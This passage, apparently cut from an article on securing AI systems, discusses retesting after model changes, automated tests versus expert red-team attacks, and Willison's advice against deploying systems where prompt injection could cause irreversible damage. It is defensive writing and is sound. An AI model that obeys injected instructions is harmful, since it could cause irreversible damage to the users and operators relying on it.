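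Any retraining, new threshold or change of model calls for another round of testing. The fixed tests can run automatically on every version, while expert attacks may be affordable only before major releases. Operators can limit the damage an attack could do before testing is finished. Willison still advises against deploying any system in which a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage, even though he thinks developers have made such attacks much harder.
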